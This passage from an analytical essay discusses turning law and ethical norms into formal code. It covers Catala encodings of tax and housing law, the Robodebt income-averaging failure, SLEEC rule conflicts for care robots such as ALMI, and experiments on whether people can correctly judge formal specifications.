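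The tests had missed the error because none of them described such a family. Comparing the code with the articles revealed it. The error was in a simulator that estimates what people might receive, so it does not show that the benefits agency paid any family the wrong amount.

It is less clear how well other lawyers could do this kind of reading. The researchers gave 18 law students without programming experience a short introduction to Catala and ten minutes with the code for part of Section 121. They had put a deliberate error in the code, a reversed "less than or equal" sign. After another 15 minutes of questions and answers, seven students said they could certify that the code did exactly what the law required, but only two of the seven had spotted the error. Merigoux and colleagues call this very encouraging after a two-hour session, and they note that the students, who were French,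 did not know American tax law. But the other five were ready to certify a faulty translation, which is a poor result for anyone who plans to rely on lawyers to certify code.

### Unnoticed choices in French housing benefits

French housing benefits are a harder test, with six methods of calculation and many exceptions. About 5.5 million people receive them, at a cost of some 18 billion euros a year. The National Family Allowances Fund (CNAF) calculates them with CRISTAL, a system that dates from about 1997. Merigoux, Alauzen and Slimani (2022) report in *Règles, calcul et politique* that they wanted to compare CRISTAL with the law but found its published code unreadable, and that CNAF had not published the code of a newer component.

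They therefore rewrote the program from the law. They collected 106 pages of legislation and regulations and turned them into 7,000 lines of code. This took 50 hours of joint work by a lawyer and a programmer, plus another 120 hours of legal research and programming. They also interviewed ten officials in the ministries that supervise CNAF. CNAF's IT managers gave few replies, so the account of how the agency works comes mainly from people outside it.

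*Rules, Computation and Politics*, the English version of the study, sorts the choices that developers had made without anyone noticing into imprecision, simplification and "invisibilization" (making something disappear from view). Some of these choices appear in the application form. It asks for a child's date of conception, which is medical information, probably because that date makes the calculation easier. It also simplifies the description of a family's situation in a way that could confuse applicants. In one borderline case, a possibility that would favour the applicant may have been overlooked. Each of these choices affects what people must disclose or what they receive, although none looks like a policy decision.

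The law contained mistakes. One ministerial order gave an amount as 459 euros instead of 59.47, and another lacked a table of parameters. A program that followed the first order exactly would have used a figure nearly eight times larger than officials intended. The team reported the problems, and an order of 29 July 2022 corrected them.

The interviews raise a more basic doubt about public authorisation. Housing ministry engineers, rather than lawyers, write the detailed regulations, which resemble technical standards more than products of political debate. If CNAF reports that it cannot implement a rule, the ministry rewrites the rule. The supervising ministries cannot access CNAF's source code and lack the expertise to inspect it, and CNAF chooses the improvement targets that they set for it. Parliament can delegate details, but a specification copied from these regulations takes much of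 its content from officials and programmers, and some of that content began as a limitation of the old software.

### When several people encode the same provisions

One way to measure how much a translator adds is to have several people translate the same text separately. Witt, Huggins, Governatori and Buckley did this with provisions of the Australian Copyright Act. Three experienced coders wrote them in defeasible deontic logic, a formal language for obligations and permissions whose rules can give way to exceptions. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) reports how far they agreed when they worked fully independently:

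| What the researchers compared | Identical | Same meaning in different form |
|---|---|---|
| Terms, such as the name for an act or a type of work | 0–10% | about 50% |
| Whole rules | 0% | about 3% |

These figures probably overstate how much the coders disagreed about the law. Two encodings of a rule match only if all their terms match. If coders agree on each term half the time, and a rule contains five terms, they will agree on all five about 3 per cent of the time (0.5⁵), even if they never disagree about how the terms fit together. The coders settled on a shared vocabulary before a second round of encoding, which is a sensible precaution for any such project. It would also help to know whether the encodings produced different results in actual cases, since two programs can be written quite differently and still produce the same results.

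In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) asked 15 teams to turn an extract from the US Bankruptcy Code into an online tool that tells people whether bankruptcy would cancel their debts. Nine teams consisted of one or two computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with an advanced law student. All 25 participants finished before the five-hour limit.

The extract lists debts that survive bankruptcy, including child support and certain student loans. Courts agree that each debt must be considered separately, so someone who owes child support can still have her medical bills cancelled. They disagree about when a student loan can be cancelled. The statute allows it if repaying the loan would cause "undue hardship", but doesn't define the phrase. Most federal appeals courts require the debtor to prove three things, while two circuits use a more lenient test that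 considers all the circumstances. The correct code for this phrase therefore depends on where the debtor lives.

Most of the tools, including those built with a law student, gave wrong legal advice and made the law look stricter than it is. None of the participants recognised the errors in their own tools. One computer scientist said, "Maybe I'm missing something, but this seems very simple." The computer scientists spent a median of 7 minutes on legal research, compared with 31 for the law students, and some took definitions from other areas of law. Several teams concluded that a fraudster could escape his debts by taking out a student loan. They found this odd but kept the reading because the law's wording seemed to support it.

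So the advice to put a lawyer on the team, which Catala also relies on, failed in this experiment. Much of the difference may come from how the teams worked. In the mixed teams, the law student interpreted the law and the computer scientist wrote the code. Five of the six turned to written outlines or flowcharts because spoken instructions led to misunderstandings, and in half of the mixed teams the law student did not help with testing. Catala's pairs, by contrast, read each paragraph of the law and write its code together. Among the pairs of computer scientists, too, those who researched the law together corrected each other's misreadings, while those who divided the research accepted whatever their partner reported.

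This explanation is plausible but untested. Nobody has compared the two ways of working on the same statute, and the Catala researchers assessed their own projects. Escher and colleagues warn that their sessions resemble work at legal hackathons and small charities more than work at a large company with years to refine its product.

### A rule that was not in the law

The most damaging additions can come from policy rather than from a programmer's misreading. In 2015 the Australian government began the Robodebt scheme, a budget measure to recover supposed welfare overpayments dating back to the 2010–11 financial year. It relied heavily on income averaging, which takes a person's total earnings over a long period and divides them evenly among the fortnights in that period.

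For example, a woman might earn 2,000 dollars in each of 13 fortnights, then lose her job and claim benefits for the next 13, when she earns nothing. Her income for the year is 26,000 dollars. Averaging spreads this evenly over all 26 fortnights, at 1,000 dollars each, so she appears to have had an income while on benefits.

Suppose, using invented rates, that the benefit is 600 dollars a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above 200. The woman had no income, so she was entitled to the full 600 dollars, and she received it. With an apparent income of 1,000 dollars, she would have been entitled to only 200. The program therefore calculates an overpayment of 400 dollars in each of the 13 fortnights and bills her for 5,200 dollars, although she owes nothing.

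The averaging rule was at fault because it depends on the domain assumption that people earn at a steady rate. Tests on people with steady wages would have passed. The rule fails for people with intermittent work, who are also likely to move on and off benefits.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023 that the scheme's use of averaging neither produced accurate results nor complied with the income calculation provisions of the Social Security Act. The report's preface, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), calls averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology" for deciding what a person is entitled to. The Federal Court had found the scheme unlawful in late 2019. The government then settled a class action and reduced to zero all debts based wholly or partly on averaging, according to an overview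 of the inquiry by APRA (2024), an Australian financial regulator.

Better translation tools would not have stopped Robodebt, because averaging was part of the design. A Catala file would at least have made the problem easy to see, since the programmer would have had no article of the Act to put beside the averaging code. But someone outside the department would have had to see the file and have the power to object. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a statement by the government that later replaced the one responsible, gives the number of victims as more than 500,000. By its account, stakeholders had already done the validation, and the earlier ministers dismissed or ignored concerns from victims, public servants, community organisations and legal experts for almost five years.

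### Language models as translators

Manually encoding even one benefit takes weeks, so researchers have tried using large language models instead. *Legal Requirements Translation from Law* (2025), for example, has a model express legal provisions in Python using only a fixed set of components for rules, conditions and cross-references. This deals with part of the vocabulary problem that the copyright coders had, but the model still has to interpret each provision.

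In one test in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025), models had to translate the facts of tax cases and some of the statutory rules into logic programs, without a human translation to copy. All the larger models solved at least 10 per cent of the cases, and OpenAI's o3 did comparatively well. The paper suggests that whole legal systems could eventually be translated into logic programs, and that legislators could then see sooner how an amendment would affect tax revenue. Models have improved a great deal since o3, so these scores probably understate what they can do now.

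Detecting a model's mistakes may be the more lasting difficulty. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a trial in which a January 2024 version of ChatGPT-4 translated four legal statements into a formal logic. The author had developed the code for that logic with the model and judged the results alone, yet overlooked three of the model's failures until preparing the paper. The model is old and four statements are very few, but the author made the same kind of error as the law students who certified faulty Catala code, despite having much more expertise.

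*From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models* (2026) tests decision models generated by a language model against an unusually realistic reference, the handmade models that citizens and businesses use to comply with environmental rules under the Dutch Environment and Planning Act. The study compares the structure of the two sets of models and runs both to see whether they reach the same outcomes. Comparing outcomes avoids penalising a generated model for differences of style. Even a perfect score would show only that the generated models match the interpretation of the Act held by the people who built the official ones.

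### Who may choose the reading

*Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* states that each encoding of a law is an interpretation, and that only the judiciary can give an authentic one. Courts interpret only the provisions at issue in the disputes that reach them, so most of a statute has no authoritative interpretation against which to check an encoding.

Some gaps in the law are accidental. Merigoux describes syntactic ambiguities, as when poor punctuation leaves it unclear which clauses an "and" connects, and structural ones, as when two articles set different amounts for the same quantity. Drafters can repair both by stating more exactly what they meant. Conceptual ambiguity, however, is often deliberate. "Undue hardship" lets a debtor argue that her own circumstances qualify, and a judge decides. If a program contains one fixed definition, she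 cannot make that argument. Merigoux compares her position to that of a defendant who may use only the prosecutor's interpretation of the law. *From Legal Contracts to Legal Calculi* (2022) makes the more general point that code is always more specific than the law it implements, which gives developers the power to build in their own reading.

A program can preserve some of this openness by asking the user to choose between known interpretations, though Merigoux points out that adding them takes a lot of work and that nobody can foresee them all. It can also collect the facts about hardship and pass the case to an official, which seems better when a decision depends on a deliberately vague term.

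Lawmakers may also not have anticipated the kind of system that now applies their law. Suppose an old statute requires the clinic to see urgent patients "without undue delay". Its drafters were thinking of a doctor who judges one patient at a time. A program that orders the whole waiting list needs a rule for how much longer one patient may wait so that another can be seen sooner, and the lawmakers never voted on such a rule. Existing law probably leaves even more undecided for AI agents that act in many areas of law at once, which is one reason for ARIA's project on law-following AI.

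A legislature could try to remove the doubt by enacting the code itself. *The Legislative Recipe* (2021) compares this with Canada, where drafters reconcile common law and civil law terms with help from experts trained in both. The comparison fails because both sets of terms come from existing legal traditions, and code has no such tradition. Enacting code would also turn programming errors into law. Supporters of "code is law" on the Ethereum blockchain accepted this in principle, but the doctrine declined after an attacker exploited a flaw in the code of TheDAO, an investment fund run by a program. A safer approach is to treat the code as an agency's published reading of the statute, which anyone can challenge by appealing to the statute itself.

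Supporters of rules as code can reply that encoding exposes ambiguities that readers of the prose overlook, which can then go back to the legislature. The French work supports this. The housing team's questions led to a corrected order within months of its study, and a conflict error in Catala can identify two provisions that nobody has ranked. This argument seems decisive to me for accidental gaps, and it would justify encoding a bill before parliament votes on it.

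The reply is weaker when the ambiguity is deliberate. A vague phrase may be the only wording a majority could agree on, and sending it back may produce deadlock or another vague phrase. It also matters who answers. A ministerial order corrected the French mistakes, which was appropriate for a misprint, but the same route allowed the rules to be changed to fit CNAF's technical limits.

A lawyer and a programmer who encode a statute for the clinic should list every question the text did not answer, the answer they used, and who had the authority to give it. If the question comes from a misprint, the ministry that made the misprint should answer it. If the statute lets the clinic decide what counts as undue delay, the manager can ask patients for their views, as with any other line in the draft.

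## Writing formal rules with stakeholders and finding conflicts between them

Legislators have seldom specified what a care robot should do when someone who has fallen refuses help. The robot still needs a rule, and neither an engineer nor a lawyer is obviously the right person to write it alone. Researchers, mostly at the universities of York and Toronto, have developed a procedure in which a mixed group writes such rules and software then checks them. They call these SLEEC rules, after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms they try to capture.

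Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022), in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, describe the original procedure, using the example of a robot that helps people dress. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, extend it to cover an AI agent's development from the first plans to deployment. Their example is ALMI, a prototype robot that supports a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. ALMI helps its user cook a simple pasta dish and calls for help if it finds someone on the floor or if there is a fire.

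### From capabilities to rules

The group starts by listing what the robot can sense and do. Some items are events, which happen at an instant, such as a smoke alarm or a call to emergency support. Others are measures, which the robot can look up when it needs them, such as whether the user is busy. The list partly determines which norms matter. Townsend and colleagues point out that an infrared motion sensor has limited privacy implications, while a camera-based one raises more concerns.

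Next the group names the principles at stake. Townsend and colleagues begin with seven duties from the moral philosopher W. D. Ross, such as justice and not harming others, and add principles from law, professional codes, and religious and social custom. They leave the list unranked because they think a principle's importance depends on the situation. For ALMI, the main principles are helping the user, not harming her and respecting her autonomy.

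A robot cannot detect autonomy, so the group looks for a proxy that the robot can detect. For ALMI, the proxy is the user's assent to a call, which the robot checks by voice recognition. Assent does not capture everything autonomy involves. A woman with a broken hip who says "I'm fine, don't fuss" has refused a call, but her daughter might doubt that obeying her respects her autonomy. Townsend and colleagues accept that rules about other principles, such as privacy, may also be incomplete.

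With the stand-ins chosen, the group writes rules of the form "when, then, within, unless". In the SLEEC language, the rule about fires reads *when SmokeDetectorAlarm then CallEmergencySupport within 2 minutes*. Calinescu and colleagues list three sample rules for ALMI, which in ordinary words are:

- R1: when it is mealtime, then tell the user within 10 minutes, unless she is occupied, in which case remind her later.
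- R2: when the smoke alarm sounds, then call emergency support within 2 minutes.
- R3: when a person is on the floor, then call emergency support within 4 minutes, unless the person does not assent, in which case make no call for 4 minutes.

The "unless" parts are called defeaters, and a rule can have several. A rule for DAISY, a robot that assesses patients in an emergency department, forbids it to examine patients of a certain religion, unless the patient directs otherwise, unless there is a medical emergency. If several defeaters apply, the last one takes precedence, here the emergency. A program in Catala, the language for tax and benefits law, halts when two unranked exceptions apply. In a SLEEC rule, the last defeater applies without any such warning, so whoever orders the defeaters also ranks the values behind them.

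The group then reviews each rule and asks whom it might harm. For the dressing robot, the group started with a rule that the robot opens the curtains when the user asks. Someone noticed that the user might be undressed at the time, so the group added an exception. A new exception can raise new concerns, so the group repeats the review until nobody has any. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) uses the same process and stops when the set of rules is stable and free of conflict. However, a set can be stable only because someone who would have objected was not invited.

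### An alarm one minute after a fall

Each of ALMI's rules looks reasonable by itself. But suppose the user falls and does not agree to a call, and the smoke alarm sounds a minute later.

| Minute | What happens | Smoke-alarm rule (R2) | Fall rule (R3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | She falls and does not assent | Does not apply yet | Forbids a call until minute 4 |
| 1 | The smoke alarm sounds | Requires a call by minute 3 | Still forbids a call |
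| 3 | The fire deadline arrives | Broken if the robot has not called | Broken if the robot has called |
| 4 | The ban ends | Already too late | No longer forbids a call |

The robot must break one of the rules. More generally, if the alarm sounds *a* minutes after the fall, R2 requires a call between minute *a* and minute *a* + 2, while R3 forbids one between minute 0 and minute 4. The robot cannot obey both if *a* + 2 ≤ 4, which means that the conflict arises whenever the alarm sounds within two minutes of the fall. If it sounds at minute 3, the robot can wait for the ban to end and call before minute 5. (Calinescu and colleagues' discussion of the conflict mentions a ban of three minutes, but their table of rules says four, and the calculation uses four.)

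They suggest shortening the ban to one minute. The timing works because any ban shorter than two minutes leaves some time for the fire call, and one minute is the longest such ban in whole minutes. But the change applies to every fall, including the great majority that don't coincide with a fire. A user who refuses help now has one minute, rather than four, before the robot may override her.

There are other ways to make the rules consistent:

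- Keep the four-minute ban but lift it when the smoke alarm sounds. The user's refusal then counts for as long as before, except in a fire.
- Suspend the fire rule while a refusal is in force. This protects her refusal completely, at the expense of her safety and that of her neighbours.
- Allow five minutes for the fire call. The robot can then always wait for the ban to end, but the fire brigade may also come later when nobody has fallen.

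A checker would accept any of these, so people have to choose between them by deciding how much a refusal should count against the risk of a fire. They can first check whether the rules' vocabulary has created part of the conflict. ALMI has a single event for calling emergency support, so refusing an ambulance also means refusing the fire brigade. If the engineers split the event in two, the robot could report the fire and still respect her refusal of an ambulance. This would remove the contradiction but not the whole trade-off, because a call about the fire would still bring strangers into her home.

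Calinescu and colleagues seem to have made another choice without pointing it out. When they describe how the finished robot enforces its rules, the smoke alarm takes priority over the ban on calls after a fall. This is the first alternative in the list, but it does not appear in their revised rules, so a stakeholder who approved those rules would not have seen it.

*Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes the same kind of conflict between a rule that requires the system to notify a caregiver and a rule that blocks the notification to protect the user's autonomy and privacy. In *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*, Townsend, Parnell and Getir Yaman (2025) give choosing safety over autonomy as an example of the value judgements that autonomous agents may have to make.

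### What the tools check

Few people would find such a conflict by reading ALMI's 39 rules. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) presents LEGOS-SLEEC, a tool that checks a set of rules for four kinds of fault. S is again the set of traces that the rules allow.

A rule is *redundant* if removing it leaves S unchanged. Suppose the dressing robot must open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request. If other rules require it to signal as soon as it gets the request and to open the curtains within 20 minutes of the signal, the 30-minute rule adds nothing. Redundancy is the least serious fault, and a group may choose to keep such a rule.

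Rules can conflict in two ways. In a vacuous conflict, the worse kind, no trace in S triggers a given rule, because triggering it always leads to breaking some rule. In a situational conflict, such as ALMI's fall and alarm, the robot can reach a point where it has broken no rule so far but every possible continuation breaks one.

Stakeholders describe behaviour they fear, which the researchers call a concern. Let S be the set of traces the rules allow, and C the set of traces in which the feared behaviour happens. The rules are insufficient, meaning too permissive, when S ∩ C is not empty.

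*Over-restrictiveness.* Stakeholders also describe something the system must be able to do. If G is the set of traces in which the system does this, the rules are over-restrictive when S ∩ G is empty.

Of the last two tests, the one for insufficiency is stricter, because a single bad trace makes the rules insufficient, while they count as over-restrictive only if they rule out every trace of the wanted kind. If the group tells the tool that ALMI must be able to call for help after a fall, R3 passes because the robot can call for anyone who assents. R3 fails only if somebody asks about a person who is unconscious. She cannot assent, so R3 forbids a call for her during the four minutes when help may matter most. A group that tests for over-restrictiveness should therefore describe each purpose narrowly and specify the people it has in mind.

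Calinescu and colleagues found this fault in R3 and fixed it by adding a measure of whether the user is responsive. The robot might ask "Are you okay?" and check for a reply. Under the revised rule, the ban lasts one minute and applies only if the user is responsive and does not assent.

The revision still leaves a gap, which is easy to miss because "does not assent" sounds like "refuses". Suppose a man has had a stroke and answers the robot with slurred words. The robot registers a reply but no assent. The rule forbids a call for one minute and never requires one after that, so ALMI could leave him on the floor without breaking any rule in the list. The tool can detect this problem only if someone enters it as a concern.

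Whether two rules conflict also depends on the definition used. Suppose the alarm sounds 90 seconds before the fall and the robot has not yet called. It has 30 seconds left, and the revised rule bans calls for the next 60. By Feng and colleagues' definition, this is still a situational conflict. Under a second method, which translates the rules into a notation for timed processes, two rules conflict only if no design of the robot could always obey both. These rules don't conflict by that standard, because a robot could obey both by reporting fires as soon as it can. An organiser who tells stakeholders that their rules are "conflict-free" should say which definition was used.

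The second method compares rules two at a time, whereas LEGOS-SLEEC checks the whole set. Suppose a robot must tell the user's daughter about a fall within five minutes, must ring the doctor within five minutes of telling her, and must not ring the doctor within ten minutes of a fall. The last two rules conflict in some situations, but when the first rule is added, every fall leads to a violation. Finding this problem requires checking all three rules together.

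LEGOS-SLEEC finds situational conflicts in which one rule blocks the response that another requires, but Feng and colleagues say that it does not cover another class of situational conflicts, which arise without such a block. A situational conflict could therefore exist even when the tool reports none.

### From rules to logic and back to words

To find a conflict, LEGOS-SLEEC translates each rule into a statement about events and times. Two of ALMI's rules become, roughly:

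- for every smoke alarm at time a, there is a call at some time c with a ≤ c ≤ a + 2;
- for every fall at time f without assent, there is no call at any time c with f ≤ c ≤ f + 4.

The tool then uses a solver, a program that searches for values that make a set of statements true, to check whether any trace satisfies all the statements. If the fall is at minute 0 and the alarm is at minute 1, the first statement requires a call between minutes 1 and 3, and the second forbids any call between minutes 0 and 4. No value of c satisfies both, and the solver returns a proof of this.

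The proof would mean little to most carers, so LEGOS-SLEEC works backwards from its last step to the clauses that the contradiction depends on and leaves out the rest. For ALMI, the report would give the sequence of events and highlight the two-minute deadline and the four-minute ban. It would omit the mealtime rule, which plays no part in the contradiction. When a set of rules is insufficient, the explanation is simpler. The tool shows the trace the solver found, in which the robot obeys every rule but the feared behaviour still happens.

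A counterexample can also reveal a fault in the robot's design when the rules are fine. Calinescu and colleagues describe a version of ALMI designed to finish its current task before responding to an emergency. The user falls while the robot is fetching ingredients, and although she assents to a call, it comes five minutes after the fall instead of four. The engineers can correct this without consulting anyone, because the fix doesn't sacrifice anything the rules protect. In the case of the fall and the alarm, by contrast, the stakeholders have to decide which rule should change.

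### Facts that everyone takes for granted

The tools don't account for the meaning of the words in a rule. Suppose one rule makes a robot mute its notifications when its battery is low, and another makes it send the user a warning when its battery is low. The rules conflict because a muted robot cannot deliver a warning, but the solver finds no conflict because it treats muting and warning as unrelated events. The fact that connects them is missing from D in Zave and Jackson's formula.

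Feng, Marsso and colleagues (2024), in *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4 to supply such facts. The model proposed relations between pairs of events or measures, for example that two events contradict each other or that one must happen before the other. A second program removed proposals that contradicted one another. Then an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher and a psychologist marked each remaining proposal as correct or incorrect.

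They accepted 53 of 103 proposals, but the rate varied greatly between systems. They accepted 19 of 27 for a forest-protection drone and only 6 of 25 for a self-driving car. Even so, adding the accepted facts revealed 13 faults in rule sets that researchers had already analysed. Six of these faults were rules that could never be triggered without a violation. Reviewing the proposals took between 4 and 30 minutes per system. GPT-4 is several generations old, and newer models would probably make fewer false proposals.

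This seems a good use of a language model, because people can judge a plain statement about the world without knowing formal logic. It draws on what stakeholders know about the domain as well as what they want. But if reviewers wrongly accept that two events can't happen together, the solver will ignore every trace in which they do, and some of those traces may be dangerous.

### What the trials measured

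The largest trial had eight participants: two engineers, a safety analyst, and five people from medicine, law, psychology, philosophy and ethics. Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025) report in *LEGOS-SLEEC* that the participants wrote 233 rules for nine systems, in which the tool found 40 faults. Feng, Townsend and colleagues count 62 faults in what appear to be the same rules. These counts amount to about one fault for every four to six rules. According to the earlier paper, the teams had already met to review the rules by hand and agree on them, so the tool found faults that their review had missed.

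The participants also found the first version of the tool frustrating. It did not flag misspelt names or undefined events, so they had to guess what was wrong. Its conflict reports listed the value of every measure at every moment, and the systems had about 25 measures on average. Kolyakov and colleagues cut the reports down to the relevant values. To compare the two versions, they had a philosopher, a software engineer, a psychologist and a doctor each use the old version on some systems and the new version on others.

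On average, they understood and resolved a conflict in about 43 per cent less time with the new reports, and an insufficiency in about 52 per cent less. All four improved. But each person used the two versions on different systems, and the new version also completed words as they typed. For an insufficiency, the new version listed existing rules that mentioned the relevant events, which helped when there were three such rules but much less when there were nine.

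Feng, Marsso and colleagues tested the whole procedure on two more systems, a phone application called Tabiat for people with chronic lung disease and a robot called Casper for people with dementia. The participants worked in two pairs, a philosopher with a psychologist and a lawyer with a doctor.

| How the pair worked | System | Rules | Conflicts | Redundant rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without guidance, checked by hand | Tabiat | 19 | 0 | 0 |
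| Guided steps, checked by hand | Casper | 57 | 24 | 12 |
| Guided steps and tools | Tabiat | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided steps and tools | Casper | 26 | 0 | 0 |

The researchers conclude that guidance makes a set of rules more comprehensive and that the tools then keep it consistent, though this takes at least twice as long. That is plausible, but the table also shows no conflicts for the pair who worked without guidance, mainly because they wrote few rules, about separate things. A set with no rules would have no conflicts either. For Casper, the pair with the tools wrote fewer than half as many rules as the pair without them. Some of the 31 extra rules were surely repetition, but others may have covered situations that the pair with the tools never considered, and a count of conflicts cannot distinguish the two. However, participants who used the tools said that checking for insufficiency and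 over-restrictiveness made them more confident that they had written enough rules.

The second checking method reports a conflict as a sequence of events, measure values and clock ticks, which few lawyers could read. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) presents a more recent tool that uses a language model to explain these conflicts. The model is given the sequence, the rules and a description of the system. It then describes in ordinary language a scenario in which the rules conflict and suggests two repairs.

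The researchers tested the model with two small groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology, who had 25 minutes to fix rules containing deliberate faults. With the model's help, both groups resolved all four faults, one in half the time and the other just within the limit. Without it, each group resolved only two of four. The participants liked the explanations and felt more confident, although some of the model's suggestions had faulty syntax.

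This trial counted a set of rules as a success if they no longer conflicted, and did not measure whether the participants agreed with the final rules. For ALMI, a model might suggest shortening the ban or extending the fire deadline, and a tired group could accept either change just to clear the error message, without discussing whether a fire should override a refusal at all. An organiser can reduce this risk by asking the group what the robot should do in the scenario before showing any suggested repair.

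### Who wrote the rules

Townsend and colleagues want the rules to come from consulting users, carers, advocacy groups, community leaders and members of the public, as well as experts. Calinescu and colleagues ask for a representative selection of stakeholders. The trials fall far short of this, as the largest had eight participants, all professionals. In Feng, Townsend and colleagues' paper on that trial, the stakeholders were also co-authors, as were the non-technical participants in the work with GPT-4. Both papers kept the people who built the tools separate from those who tried them, which is a sensible precaution, but colleagues on the same project are still more patient than most users.

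Potential users and their carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona helped ALMI's developers choose the robot's two tasks, including responding to falls. In later research, two technical and two non-technical stakeholders wrote ALMI's 39 rules. There is no sign that any potential users helped to decide what the robot should do when a user says no.

This is a serious weakness by Townsend and colleagues' own account. They think consultation gives the rules legitimacy. If that is right, rules that professionals wrote on behalf of people with dementia have less of it, however consistent those rules are. Townsend and colleagues do not claim that discussion will settle conflicts between values. It may expose deeper disagreement, and they think people have to live with some moral conflicts.

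One could reply that these were tests of a tool, and that a real project would invite the users. The tests support the narrower claim that a lawyer or a philosopher can write SLEEC rules with some help, but not yet the claim that the language is accessible to non-technical stakeholders in general. Studies of how well people read formal logic give some reason for caution about that broader claim. But future users can take part without writing rules. Someone who could never write R3 may have a firm view about what the robot should do in the minute after the alarm, and the conflict checker is good at finding such moments to ask about.

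Rules can also be consistent with each other but fail to capture what stakeholders intended. ALMI's mealtime rule lets the robot delay the reminder if the user is occupied. None of the three sample rules specifies when the later reminder must come, or requires one at all. Unless another of the 39 rules fills the gap, the robot could postpone the lunch reminder all day for a woman who forgets to eat, and the conflict checker would not detect the problem. Her carer would probably notice it at once. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023), which works out how robots can reason with such rules, also states that an ethical review of the whole system remains essential.

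### Open challenges

In March 2026, Calinescu and colleagues listed five problems that the procedure has not solved. One is how to turn published principles into rules. A developer cannot work out what a dressing robot should do from a principle such as human dignity alone, so each project has to write its own rules. The researchers suggest shared collections of requirements for particular kinds of system. These would save effort, but a project that copies a rule about refusals also adopts someone else's decision about how much weight to give them.

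They also lack a way to settle conflicts between values and to decide when a set of rules is sufficient. They quote Alan Turing's remark that no set of rules can say what a person should do in every conceivable set of circumstances, and they call for methods of deliberation with formal criteria for stopping. Until such methods exist, a group that cannot agree can vote, which raises other difficulties, or cancel the project. Calinescu and colleagues consider cancellation a good outcome if the alternative is an agent that violates people's norms. In principle, this gives stakeholders the power to rule out a system, which Delgado and colleagues found in none of their 80 projects. But the account of the procedure includes no example of a project cancelled for this reason.

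The remaining technical problems also affect what stakeholders are agreeing to. Engineers must connect a word such as "assent" to particular sensor readings and decide how long assent lasts. People usually think of consent as lasting days or weeks, while a robot makes decisions in fractions of a second. If a user agreed on Monday that ALMI may call for help, the rule does not specify whether that agreement covers a fall on Thursday. Recognising such subtle differences in a situation may also take more computing power than an affordable robot has.

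Individual users also differ, and developers may not learn how until the robot is in somebody's home. One person may want the robot to respect her refusal whatever happens, while another may ask in advance that it ignore anything she says when she is confused. Calinescu and colleagues want agents to adapt to such wishes without losing the guarantees that engineers proved before deployment. A cautious approach would let each user choose between a few versions of a rule that engineers have already checked together with the other rules.

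The last problem is competence, since non-technical stakeholders propose rules that no robot could follow and engineers overlook what a norm was meant to protect. Calinescu and colleagues propose teaching engineers about norms and everyone else about what AI can and cannot do. That could help the professionals in such groups, but it would do little for a man with dementia or a daughter who has one free evening. A procedure that relies on their judgement therefore has to make the rules easier to understand.

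## Making the specification readable enough for stakeholders to check

Researchers often recommend formal specifications as human-readable. The terms in a temporal-logic rule refer to things a person can name, such as a missed appointment or a smoke alarm, while most of the numbers inside a neural network do not. But even when a rule has only one exact meaning, a carer may misread it and approve behaviour that she would have rejected had she understood it. Researchers have run surprisingly few experiments on whether people can tell from a formal specification what a system will do.

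### Judging rules for a game

The most direct test comes from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, an American defence research centre. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 adults to judge rules for playing capture the flag on a grid. To win, the blue team had to bring a flag home while avoiding any red players, who never moved. Each participant saw a starting position and a specification in signal temporal logic, which describes quantities that change over time, such as the distance between two players. The specification limited the plans blue could follow, and the participant had to decide whether every plan within those limits would win.

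Suppose a specification requires a blue player to reach the flag within 20 steps and to stay at least two squares away from every red player. This doesn't guarantee a win, although it sounds as if it does, because the player could reach the flag and then stand still. A stakeholder checking whether the specification ensures a win should therefore reject it. The clinic's staff faced the same kind of task with the 30-day rule, which a program could satisfy by deleting patients.

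The 62 participants came largely from a pool of volunteers from the general public. Most had little or no background in formal methods, though 13 counted as familiar with them. After a tutorial and practice questions with feedback, each participant judged 30 cases and earned a small fee plus 67 cents for every correct answer. The specifications came in three formats: the raw formula, an indented English text that translated every symbol, and a decision tree.

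On average, participants answered 45 per cent of the cases correctly, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. They chose from three answers: the specification is valid, it is invalid because no plan can satisfy it, or it is invalid because it allows a plan that loses. Random guessing would score about 33 per cent, but because half of the specifications were valid, always answering "valid" would score about 50 per cent. Participants therefore did better than random guessing but no better than approving every specification, and the five-point gap between 45 and 50 could be luck in a sample of this size. The score slightly understates their ability, since anyone who saw that a specification was invalid but chose the wrong reason got no credit.

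The format made no significant difference to participants' accuracy, although they said in their comments that they preferred the English text to the formulas. Unfamiliar symbols therefore can't be the main difficulty, and plain English is unlikely to solve the problem. Longer or more deeply nested specifications didn't produce significantly more errors either, but all the specifications tested were short compared with the rules for a real robot.

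### Approval and confidence

Participants usually recognized valid specifications, but they also usually approved specifications that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. This bias toward approval is more dangerous than the opposite error because it lets over-permissive rules through. Patients who approve the clinic's list may have pictured one patient who gets an appointment in time and never considered the evening of the thirtieth day.

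Participants' confidence barely predicted whether they were right. Those without much training were very slightly more confident when they were correct. Those who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were highly confident whether they were right or wrong. So when an expert vouches for a specification, an organiser can learn little from how sure the expert sounds.

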